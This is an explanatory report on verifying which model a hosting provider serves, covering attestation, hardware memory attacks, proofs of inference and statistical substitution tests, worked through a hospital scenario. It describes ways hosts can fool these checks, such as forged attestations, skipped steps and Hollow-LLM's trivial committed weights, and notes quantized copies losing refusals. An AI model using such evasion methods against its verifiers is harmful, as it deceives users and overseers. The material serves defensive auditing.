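Attestation requires a processor with a protected mode, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor then runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with keys that the server's owner never holds. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). It encrypts the link between processor and GPU, and any links between GPUs. Prompts, answers and weights therefore stay hidden from the server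 owner's staff and software.

If the hospital's host used such servers, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The hospital's program sends a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old report.
3. The processor signs a report with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The channel key in the report is the one the virtual machine will use for encrypted traffic:

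report = Sign(chip key; measurement, random number, H(channel key))

4. The GPU signs a report on its own state, and releases the keys for its encrypted link only after the whole chain of reports has passed its checks.
5. The hospital's program checks the signatures against the makers' certificates and compares the measurement with a value published in advance.
6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the patient's message with the channel key and sends it.

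*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a TDX server with an NVIDIA H200 GPU took about 1.2 seconds in tests. The hospital would do this once per connection, so the delay hardly matters.

If the published value comes only from the host, a match shows only that the host is running what it chose to publish. Someone independent has to build the software from its source code and get the same measurement, which is harder when honest builds differ, as they did for quantized models. A match also doesn't show that the software works correctly, because attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026, a primer on AMD's technology).

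### The weights have to enter the measurement

The measurement covers what the virtual machine contains at launch. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so operators usually leave the weights out of the launch image and load them from a disk afterwards. Unless the host's engineers add a step to cover the weights, the signed report identifies the program that runs the model but contains nothing about the model itself.

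They can fix this by writing the expected hash into the software that the processor measures, along with an instruction to refuse anything else:

load the weights only if H(weights) = expected hash

Changing the expected hash then changes the measurement. Alternatively, the software can hash whatever weights it loads and add the result to a special register, which Intel's TDX provides for the purpose:

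new register value = H(old register value ‖ H(weights))

The processor includes the register's value in its signed report, and the software can't set the register back to an earlier value. The hospital compares the reported value with the one it recorded when it tested the model.

If the engineers skip both steps and the measured program loads whatever file it finds in a folder, the host can put the 4-bit copy there. The processor is genuine, the signature is valid, and the measurement matches the published value because the program has not changed. The hospital's check passes without detecting swap D.

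Less obvious gaps can also let the hash match a model other than the one running. If the program hashes the file on the host's disk and then reads it again to load it, the host can switch files between the two reads, so the program has to hash the bytes it has already copied into protected memory. Some inference engines can also quantize a model while loading it, in which case the hash would match the full-precision file while the GPU used rounded numbers. The measurement therefore has to include the launch options too.

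### Services that use attestation, and the slowdown

Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs and Intel TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Apple uses Private Cloud Compute to handle AI requests too large for a phone. It publishes the server software in a public log, and an iPhone sends a request only to servers whose measurements appear there. Meta has a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

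Apple and Meta built these services mainly to keep users' messages from the companies' own staff. A service could do this without including the weights in the measurement, and so without showing which model answered. An integrator that wants attestation for the hospital's purpose should ask whether the measurement includes the weights.

Confidential mode slows a busy server only slightly. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that Cai, Shi and colleagues measured an H100 in 2025 and found that the mode reduced throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4 percent with one at a time. Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU causes an important part of the slowdown, and its effect is probably smaller when many requests share each transfer. A host with many customers could offer attestation with a few percent more computing.

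### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Researchers have repeatedly exploited a weakness in these processors' memory encryption. While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. In 2025, two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, used this to extract secrets with a small device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor.

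The DDRop attack, which appeared in September 2026, uses a similar device to feed old encrypted data back to the processor. It affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel's older SGX technology, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Intel and AMD claim to defend against the host's software, including its operating system, and against someone who reads data out of the memory chips while the server is off. Both companies' security advisories exclude active tampering with the memory connection from that claim. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a startup check against one type of memory trick, and the signed report includes the result. But AMD's design still depends on whoever has the machine leaving the hardware alone. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute"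 the decision to exclude physical tampering.

That is a fair description of the product, but how much the physical attacks matter depends on who the hospital is worried about. They change little if the worry is a hacker on the internet or a curious administrator without access to the building. In swap D the suspect is the host, which may own the servers. Some attacks extract the keys that sign attestations, and a host with such a key could sign a report containing any measurement it liked. The report also doesn't show who has the machine, so the hospital can't tell whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a back room.

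*Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a second signed statement, from the cloud provider, that the machine is in one of its data centres. This would help if the hospital's host rents its servers from a large cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and gains nothing from the host's savings. Even without the second statement, attestation makes cheating much harder. A host that can now cheat by changing a setting would have to tamper with hardware and forge signatures, which takes a lot of work and carries legal risk, just to save money on inference.

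Another flaw can be exploited without a device in the memory slots. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that a client can verify a genuine protected server and end up sending its data to a malicious one. The channel key in step 3 is meant to tie the signed report to the connection, but none of the seven ways of doing this that they tested prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems. In such an attack, the hospital would receive a valid report from one machine and ratings from another.

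### A proof attached to the answer

With a proof of inference, the hospital does not have to trust a chip maker or know where the server is. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication can be far cheaper than doing it. Suppose the provider multiplies inputs U by weights W and reports the result V, each a table with n rows and n columns. Repeating the work takes about n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

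U × (W × r) = V × r

This takes about 3n² multiplications, roughly 1,400 times fewer for n = 4,096. If V is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, the test passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern proof systems use more elaborate tests, but they also rely on random checks to expose a false result.

Freivalds' checker needs to see W, and a supplier usually wants to keep its weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof gets round this. The provider first publishes a commitment, Com(W), a short fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each request x it returns an answer y and a proof π. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines the client's check as:

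Verify(architecture, x, y, Com(W), π) = accept or reject

The client accepts only if some weights match the commitment and make the stated architecture produce output y from input x. The provider has to fix its results before a hash of them determines the random numbers used in the test, so it can't tailor a false result to pass.

Producing such proofs used to be very slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a 2024 system, and found that it needed 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B, a small model. The paper's own method produces its proof in milliseconds by opening only the values along a path through the network, but each proof reveals some of the weights and checks only part of the computation.

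### FlashProve and a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic's security researchers, with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, released FlashProve, a much faster system, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the motive as swap D, in which a user cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money.

The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in any of these tests. It has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion of them for each token, according to *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system. Proving work grows with the number of parameters used, so this design greatly reduces it. One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the one previous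 proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve takes about 9 seconds of GPU time.

Proving still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. The provider also needs 39 minutes to make a one-time commitment, which covers about 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

If the hospital received 5,000 messages a day at 1,000 tokens each, including the prompt, proving every rating would occupy one H100 for about 12.6 hours a day and produce 94 GB of proofs. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible. However, FlashProve reaches its top speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes, so a nurse may act on a rating before its proof is ready.

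FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). An 800-word message plus the hospital's prompt would usually exceed that limit.

A more basic limit is that FlashProve does not prove the arithmetic that an ordinary server performs. Servers round numbers in ways that vary with the hardware, and a proof needs exact results, so FlashProve uses an integer version of a public 4-bit copy of Maverick. Song reports that in a related system by Lim and Yong, the exact-arithmetic version of a model chose the same next word as the ordinary version only about 85 percent of the time. The integer version is therefore another replacement, and to use such proofs, the hospital would have to test it and the host would have to use it to produce the answers.

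The team used the proof-checking language Lean to verify that the protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing about the weights. But Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

### FlashProve-Next

Liang Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next later the same month. It tries to prove what a normal server did, including its rounding. The provider publishes a single value, the model_id, which commits it to the exact bits of the deployed weights, their number format, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words. The server then answers as usual while recording intermediate results, and a background program later proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within normal rounding error.

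The client needs only the model_id, its own request, the visible answer and the proof, and can check them on an ordinary computer. If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the proof covers k random steps, the chance of missing every wrong step is:

(1 − σ)^k

At Song's default, σ is one half and k is 105, so the chance is 2^−105. It needs to be very small because a dishonest provider can secretly generate proofs until the sample happens to suit it. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts, and even then the chance is only 2^−41. The full proof takes 105 samples from each of three groups: the processing of the input, the generation of the answer, and the choice of words.

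The threshold lets a provider get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Replacing the whole model is still easy to catch. When Song substituted a smaller model or a 4-bit copy, the system's accounting rules counted all of the computation as wrong. Song did not test AWQ or GPTQ, the methods that caused the worst loss of refusals in Kadadekar's experiments, but they change the weights too and would probably fail the check.

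Random checks can easily miss small edits. Suppose the hospital's model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then a rating, and somebody with access to the server changes only the rating. Checking 105 random tokens would miss the change about 90 percent of the time. Song says the system does not protect against such tampering, or against some tricks designed to fool it. Song estimates that one of these tricks could skip about 70 percent of the work on the input.

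Honest hosts can also fail verification. In one test with a default setting of PyTorch, the software library that most models run on, 2,268 of 3,024 results fell outside the permitted rounding error. Correcting the numerical settings slowed the server by 1.2 to 2.7 percent.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
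| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | about 9 s per 1,000 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3 0.6B | 570 s for one answer | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and text lengths differ. Song's time is about 103 times as long as the model took to answer. It is for a mode in which the client supplies the random seed after the provider has committed itself, so 153 samples are enough. For Qwen3 4B, Song proved a whole answer with only six samples, and for a 30-billion-parameter model tested just one component, with the weights exposed. FlashProve-Next therefore remains far from the model sizes FlashProve can handle.

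Song suggests committing to every answer but proving only 1 percent of them, which would still use about as much computing as serving the model. Proving 1 percent might be enough for swap D. If the host quantized the model for everyone and couldn't predict which answers an auditor would pick, the chance that none had been audited would fall to about 5 percent after 300 messages (0.99^300).

### Swap D with each kind of evidence

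Suppose the hospital's contract requires attestation that includes the model's weights in the measurement. In the eighth week, staff save the signed values next to their test results. In the tenth week, the host loads the lower-precision copy. Either the measured program refuses the file or the register changes, and the hospital's program stops before sending a message. The staff don't know what changed, but they know their test report no longer describes the model in use. They will also get this alarm whenever the host installs a security update, so somebody has to decide each time which tests to repeat. Saved attestation reports would also help an investigator establish which model was answering on a given day, which nobody could do for Maven.

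With proofs of inference, the hospital would run its tests through the host's service, without seeing the weights, and record the commitment that the proofs matched. If the host later changed the weights, answers from the new ones would not verify against that commitment, even if the host owned the building and had tampered with every server in it. Attestation is the practical choice today because it takes less computation, and proofs of a few randomly chosen answers could supplement it as they become faster to produce. If the host offers neither, the hospital can only compare the host's answers with those of a reference copy.

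Neither kind of evidence would show the hospital that the model is safe. A provider could attest the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B that lost 68 points of its refusal rate, and could prove that this copy produced each of its harmful answers. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that a provider can even commit to trivial weights inside a nominally large architecture and still produce valid proofs, so a commitment is useful only after somebody has tested the model behind it.

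Both methods also cover only what happens once the input reaches the host. In swap C, the rewritten text-preparation module cuts off the end of a long message before the message leaves the hospital. The host could prove that the right model had rated the first 800 words, but neither method would detect the missing text.

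## Detecting a substitution from a model's answers

Comparing the host's answers with those of a reference copy needs no help from the host and costs little. When a model's weights are public, the hospital can run the reference copy on a rented server and send both copies the same messages. The results are hard to interpret because even two genuine copies of the model give different answers.

### Why honest copies disagree

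A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the hospital's model rates a borderline message "urgent" with probability 0.7 and "routine" with probability 0.3, two copies of that model, or one copy asked twice, will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A single disagreement therefore does not show that the model was swapped.

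The useful question is whether the host's answers come from the same probability distribution as the reference copy's. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy answers message x with y, and Q(y | x) the same for the host. An auditor starts from the hypothesis:

H0: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every message x and answer y

A statistical test calculates how unusual the collected answers would be if H0 were true, and raises an alarm if answers that unusual would be rare, occurring in, say, one honest case in 20. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags an honest host, and the test's power is how often it catches a real substitution. When no alarm sounds, H0 may be true, or the auditor may have collected too few answers to detect a substitution.

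Switching off the random draw, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not make its answers fully repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to the same engine 1,000 times this way and got 80 different answers. The answers differ because of rounding again. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded.

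Hosts also choose settings that they rarely document, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. They may also exclude unlikely tokens entirely, penalise repetition or put their own instructions before the user's text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that an honest host's answers can therefore follow many different distributions, and that a test calibrated on only one of them may raise more false alarms. They had earlier found that the developer of one of their test models penalises repeated tokens on its own service, so even the developer's answers can look wrong when compared with those of a plain reference copy.

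The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78 percent of the time, a small temperature change 8 percent of the time, and a change in how much the model reasoned before answering 61 percent of the time. An auditor looking for fraud would consider the reasoning flags false alarms, but the hospital would not, because its validation covers only one configuration and a large change in reasoning effort falls outside it.

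### Comparing two piles of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a practical test. The auditor asks the host and the reference copy to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. Apart from a scaling factor, the test statistic for one prompt is:

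D = (average similarity among reference answers) + (average similarity among host answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose the reference answers match one another at 12 of 50 positions on average, the host's answers match one another at 14, and a reference answer matches a host answer at 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both groups came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor can shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and count how often D is at least 8.

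In simulations, the test had a median power of 77 percent against quantized and watermarked copies. It detected every complete change of model except those between Llama models, where its power was about 75 percent. It could barely distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (a company's hosted copy of one model) at nine companies in summer 2024. All served one of four Llama models, and the test accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit copies as honest. It flagged 11 endpoints:

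| Company | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 13 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed, though the team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication. These services have had more than two years to change, so the table may no longer describe them.

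Answers from Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original weights as much as answers from an unrelated model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. This does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers were less varied than the original's, which a changed setting could also cause. The size of the difference in answers was also only a moderate guide to quality, accounting for about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between services on a programming test.

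### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the host per prompt. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts once each to the host and 100 times each to the reference copy.

The reference copy then scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. For each token in the answer, the auditor finds its place in the reference copy's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that place, and averages over the answer. An answer made only of first choices scores zero. The host's answer gets a rank r among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt:

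r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 66 reference answers score lower than the host's, 8 tie with it and U is 0.5, then r = (66 + 0.5 × 8) / 100 = 0.70.

If the host runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and could land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the ranks then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host's model prefers words that the reference copy finds unlikely, the ranks crowd towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

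ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest rank. For five prompts, the formula compares the sorted ranks with 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Take two imaginary hosts:

- Host 1 has ranks 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.88. The squared differences add up to 0.0037, and ω² = 0.0167 + 0.0037 = 0.02.
- Host 2 has ranks 0.71, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. The squared differences add up to 0.9035, and ω² = 0.92.

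With five prompts, an honest host scores above roughly 0.45 only 5 percent of the time, so the test flags Host 2. Five prompts can detect only a large difference like this one, so the real test uses 100.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged the test's power over those shares. The average power was 0.86 to 0.90 against a hidden jailbreaking instruction, 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, and 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit copies. The last range is hardly better than the false-alarm rate. If the hospital's host had moved from 16 bits to 8, this test would probably have missed it.

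They also ran the test 500 times on each of four hosted deployments. Llama 3.2 3B failed in more than 96 percent of trials at both Nebius and Novita. Gemma 2 9B at Nebius failed in 31 percent, below the team's 50 percent cut-off.

The fourth, Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, failed the rank test in 19 percent of trials but failed Gao's test every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left, so Gao's test, which compares answers position by position, found almost no matches. Once Zhu's team put the space back, the service failed Gao's test in 21 percent of trials. Anyone who runs such a test should read some of the flagged answers before complaining to the host.

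### Checking token by token

Gao's and Zhu's tests treat the host's random draw as unknowable. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness instead. Software draws tokens with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and anyone with the same seed and the same software gets the same draws. Most modern engines add random noise to each candidate token's score and pick the highest total:

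z(token) = score(token) + temperature × noise(token)

If the host uses a seed that the auditor knows, the noise is the same for both. The auditor feeds the host's finished answer to the reference copy, which in a single pass works out the token it would have picked at each position. The DiFR score for a position is the gap:

δ = z(token the reference copy picks) − z(token the host returned)

When the tokens match, δ is zero. Suppose "urgent" totals 9.1 on the reference copy and "routine" totals 8.7, and the host returned "routine". Then δ is 0.4, which rounding could explain, though rounding would rarely produce a gap of 5. The auditor caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest copies on several kinds of hardware.

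More than 98 percent of an honest host's tokens match, so small deviations are visible. The test separated 4-bit copies from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a host that kept the weights intact but stored the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. The main score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3 30B when the auditor accepted several types of GPU as honest.

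On that model, Hugging Face's engine differed from the reference engine about as much as the 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues leave users to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. The hospital's answer should depend on which engine it used in its trial.

DiFR needs the model's weights, a host that accepts a seed, and knowledge of how the host samples tokens. Without a shared seed, the auditor can request answers at temperature zero, where the software picks the most likely token without adding random noise. DiFR did this in November 2025 with five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each.

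Groq's answers were close to those of a 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of the gap. Using the older template is not a sign of cheating, but an integrator that had validated the model with the newer one would be relying on tests of a different configuration.

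### Using the maker's own service as the reference

Many open models are too large for most customers to run. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, note that the smallest recommended set-up for Kimi K2 takes 16 GPUs. Their method, developed at Tencent, uses the maker's official paid service as the reference, which must report token probabilities. The host under test only has to return text.

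The first part sends 12 fixed prompts to the host 50 times each and asks for a single token, 600 requests in all. For each prompt, the auditor compares the share q of each possible answer with the reference probability p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ q × ln(q/p)

Suppose the reference gives "urgent" 0.7 and "routine" 0.3, and the host's 50 answers split 25 to 25. Then KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087. An honest host's 50 answers would seldom split exactly 35 to 15 either, so the method subtracts the average value that chance alone would produce. It then averages over the 12 prompts. (The real calculation also smooths the counts slightly.)

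The second part collects 20 answers of 500 tokens each and measures how far each one's surprisal departs from the normal level for the reference. The worst answers matter more than the average, because a host with a mixed pool of servers may usually match the reference but occasionally be far off.

Wu and colleagues tested seven services offering a DeepSeek model. The official service, checked against itself, scored −0.0007. All six third-party hosts failed, with scores from 0.12 at DeepInfra, which served an 8-bit copy, to 0.57 at Alibaba's cloud. The test covered only 12 prompts in one period, and the method cannot show whether a host changed the weights, the precision or only a setting. Because all six hosts failed, only the size of their scores can help in choosing between them.

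Those scores did not predict accuracy on a set of hard science questions. DigitalOcean had the most extreme long answers, and its success rate on a test of computer tasks fell from 82.6 percent on tasks with the least model output to 13.6 percent on those with the most. Rare bad answers could cause this drop, since a long task gives them more chances to matter. But long tasks are also harder for any model, and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison service did not widen steadily as output increased, so the drop is only weak evidence that bad answers caused it.

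### Separating odd settings from odd answers

API-TAIL is designed to detect a host that sends only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. It relies on the observation that a changed setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model adds a few very strange answers. The auditor needs the weights and one answer to each of about 200 prompts.

1. The reference copy scores each answer. At every token it computes the surprise s (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), the average surprise H it would expect there, and the variance σ². The score for the whole answer is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ². Typical answers score near zero.
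2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to about zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set the limit, the auditor runs the same procedure on answers from the reference copy under 16 to 19 plausible settings. For each setting, the auditor finds the count that only 5 percent of honest batches exceed, and the limit is the largest of these counts. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8 27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

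Mei and colleagues checked this on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a simulated host sent 10 percent of requests to a substitute, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. Adapted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests, calibrated on the same range of settings, detected none of the 10 percent substitutions they were tried on. Mei's team chose the adaptations and had an interest in the outcome, but it also ran Gao's test separately with the original ten answers per prompt, and that detected nothing either.

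A substitute is hardest to detect when it is closely related to the original model. When the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's platform, replaced the new one on long answers, the test detected the substitution at most 7 percent of the time.

The bigger problem for swap D is that Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit copies among the legitimate settings, so the test largely tolerates quantization by design. It flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints in no more than 0.3 percent of audits. It flagged some 4-bit Gemma endpoints in up to about half of audits when answers were long, but the hospital could not count on that.

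| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the host | Main weakness for swap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 reference answers per prompt | 250 | Trivial formatting changes can trigger it |
| Rank test | The weights and 100 reference answers per prompt | 100 | Misses most 8-bit copies |
| DiFR | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature zero | Enough for 300 to 5,000 tokens | Needs details of how the host draws tokens |
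| Ventor-QTest | An official service that reports probabilities | 600 of one token, plus 20 long answers | Flagged every outside host tested |
| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 | Treats 4-bit copies as honest |

### Makers that check their own hosts

A model's maker is best placed to run such comparisons. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2, publishes the code for a checker along with results for named hosts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one version of the checker, which sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host and compares the replies with those of the official service. The checker tests whether the model calls a tool, such as a search function, and whether the call is in the correct format.

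According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, customers often choose a host for speed and price and overlook less visible differences in accuracy. In its test of 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. Moonshot's faster service, Turbo, made 1,984. Its listed similarity to the standard service was at least 73 percent, so even Moonshot's two services do not match closely by this measure. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts had only 61 to 72 percent similarity in results from that autumn.

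A low score doesn't necessarily mean the weights are different. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of the widely used inference engine vLLM, describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and at first got results very different from those of Moonshot's official service. The official service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no format errors.

Moonshot has since widened the programme. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced the new version alongside the model Kimi K2.6, with reference scores for mathematics, reading text in images and answering questions about pictures. Moonshot sells access to its own models and so competes with the hosts it grades, but the tool is public, so a host that disputes its result can run the check itself.

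These tests measure ability, so they can show the hospital that a host's copy handles tools badly, but they were not designed to show whether it still rates chest pain correctly.

### Resellers of closed models

Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, but an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the maker's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to closed models, often in countries where the makers do not offer it. The paper found 17 such services used in 187 research papers.

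They audited three of the services, testing eight models on each. One method, fingerprinting, sends a model a few chosen questions and matches the replies against a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model. Three more matched the right model, but their replies were unusually different from the official service's.

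On endpoints that the team set up, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3 percent of the genuine ones and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Gao's test wrongly flagged 4.7 percent and missed 18.7 percent. The false-flag rates are too low to explain 11 failures out of 24. But one endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o. A reseller trying to save money would not substitute a larger model, so the method may be confusing closely related models.

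Most worryingly, all three resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but scored only about 37 percent on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8 percent for the official service. Each reseller agreed with the official answers on between 49.57 and 49.65 percent of questions. Such similar rates might point to a common source or setting, but the team could not establish the cause. With one jailbreak, the official service's harmfulness score was 0.90 and the resellers' were about 0.67, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

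A fingerprint is designed to stay stable when someone changes a model's settings or fine-tunes it, which helps identify who made the model. A matching fingerprint therefore doesn't show the hospital whether the model still behaves as it did in the trial. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint to identify its maker, and covers 16 commercial endpoints.

### Swap D with one request in twenty

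Suppose the hospital's host keeps the full-precision model but sends 5 percent of requests, chosen at random, to the 4-bit copy. At 5,000 messages a day, the copy would rate 250 patients' messages. The chance that a set of 60 test queries includes at least one answer from it is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

Sixty queries would have about a 95 percent chance of reaching the copy at least once. But the full-precision model could also have given most of the copy's answers. If staff can recognise only one in ten of the copy's answers as foreign, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.995^60, or 26 percent. Raising it back to 95 percent takes about 600 queries.

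Even that assumes that the genuine model's answers never look foreign. If 1 percent of them do, staff would expect about nine such answers among 600, six from the genuine model and three from the copy. An honest host would produce nine or more about 15 percent of the time, which is too often to support an accusation.

API-TAIL's power to detect a substitution depends heavily on the substitute. With 5 percent of requests diverted and 200 queries, its power ranged from zero for the previous Qwen release on its developer's platform to 96 percent for models from another family. Some tests also estimate the share of requests diverted, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) measures the error of such estimates on 16 models. The error can be large, as in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, where the estimated share was 0.53 when every request had gone to another model.

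DiFR would suit the hospital better because it makes each answer easier to recognise. If the host accepts a seed and the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its rating, most answers from the 4-bit copy should stand out individually, and 60 queries might be enough. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per answer, however, there is a 45 percent chance of flagging at least one of 60 genuine answers, so staff would need a stricter limit or a second round of queries before confronting the host.

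The hospital also has more than 60 queries to work with. DiFR, the rank test and API-TAIL all work with one answer per prompt, so staff could run them on a sample of the day's real messages, using a reference copy of the model on the hospital's own server. Patients' messages would then stay within the hospital and its existing host.

### What a matching result leaves open

A host may treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, in which case the result describes only the test queries.

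If the hospital used a closed model directly from its maker, it would have no independent reference. Some of these services do not show the model's full reasoning, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a test that relies on the short summaries they return instead. Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler option, using the service's earlier answers as the reference. Staff could save ten answers to each of 25 prompts during the hospital's trial in the eighth week, then repeat the prompts in the tenth week and compare the two sets. The comparison can reveal that something has changed since the trial, but not what the maker was running to begin with.

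The choice of prompts limits all of these tests. Most use Wikipedia passages, everyday chat or exam questions. A quantized copy can handle those normally even if it has stopped refusing most harmful requests, so an auditor who cares about refusals has to test with such requests. The hospital should likewise use its own messages, including some in Spanish and some longer than 800 words.

A random sample of messages is unlikely to reveal differences that appear only on rare inputs. Suppose one message in 100,000 has a combination of symptoms that the host's copy rates wrongly and the original rates correctly. A random sample of 200 messages has a 0.2 percent chance of including such a message. At 5,000 messages a day, the copy would receive one about every three weeks.

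## How much must be tested again after a replacement

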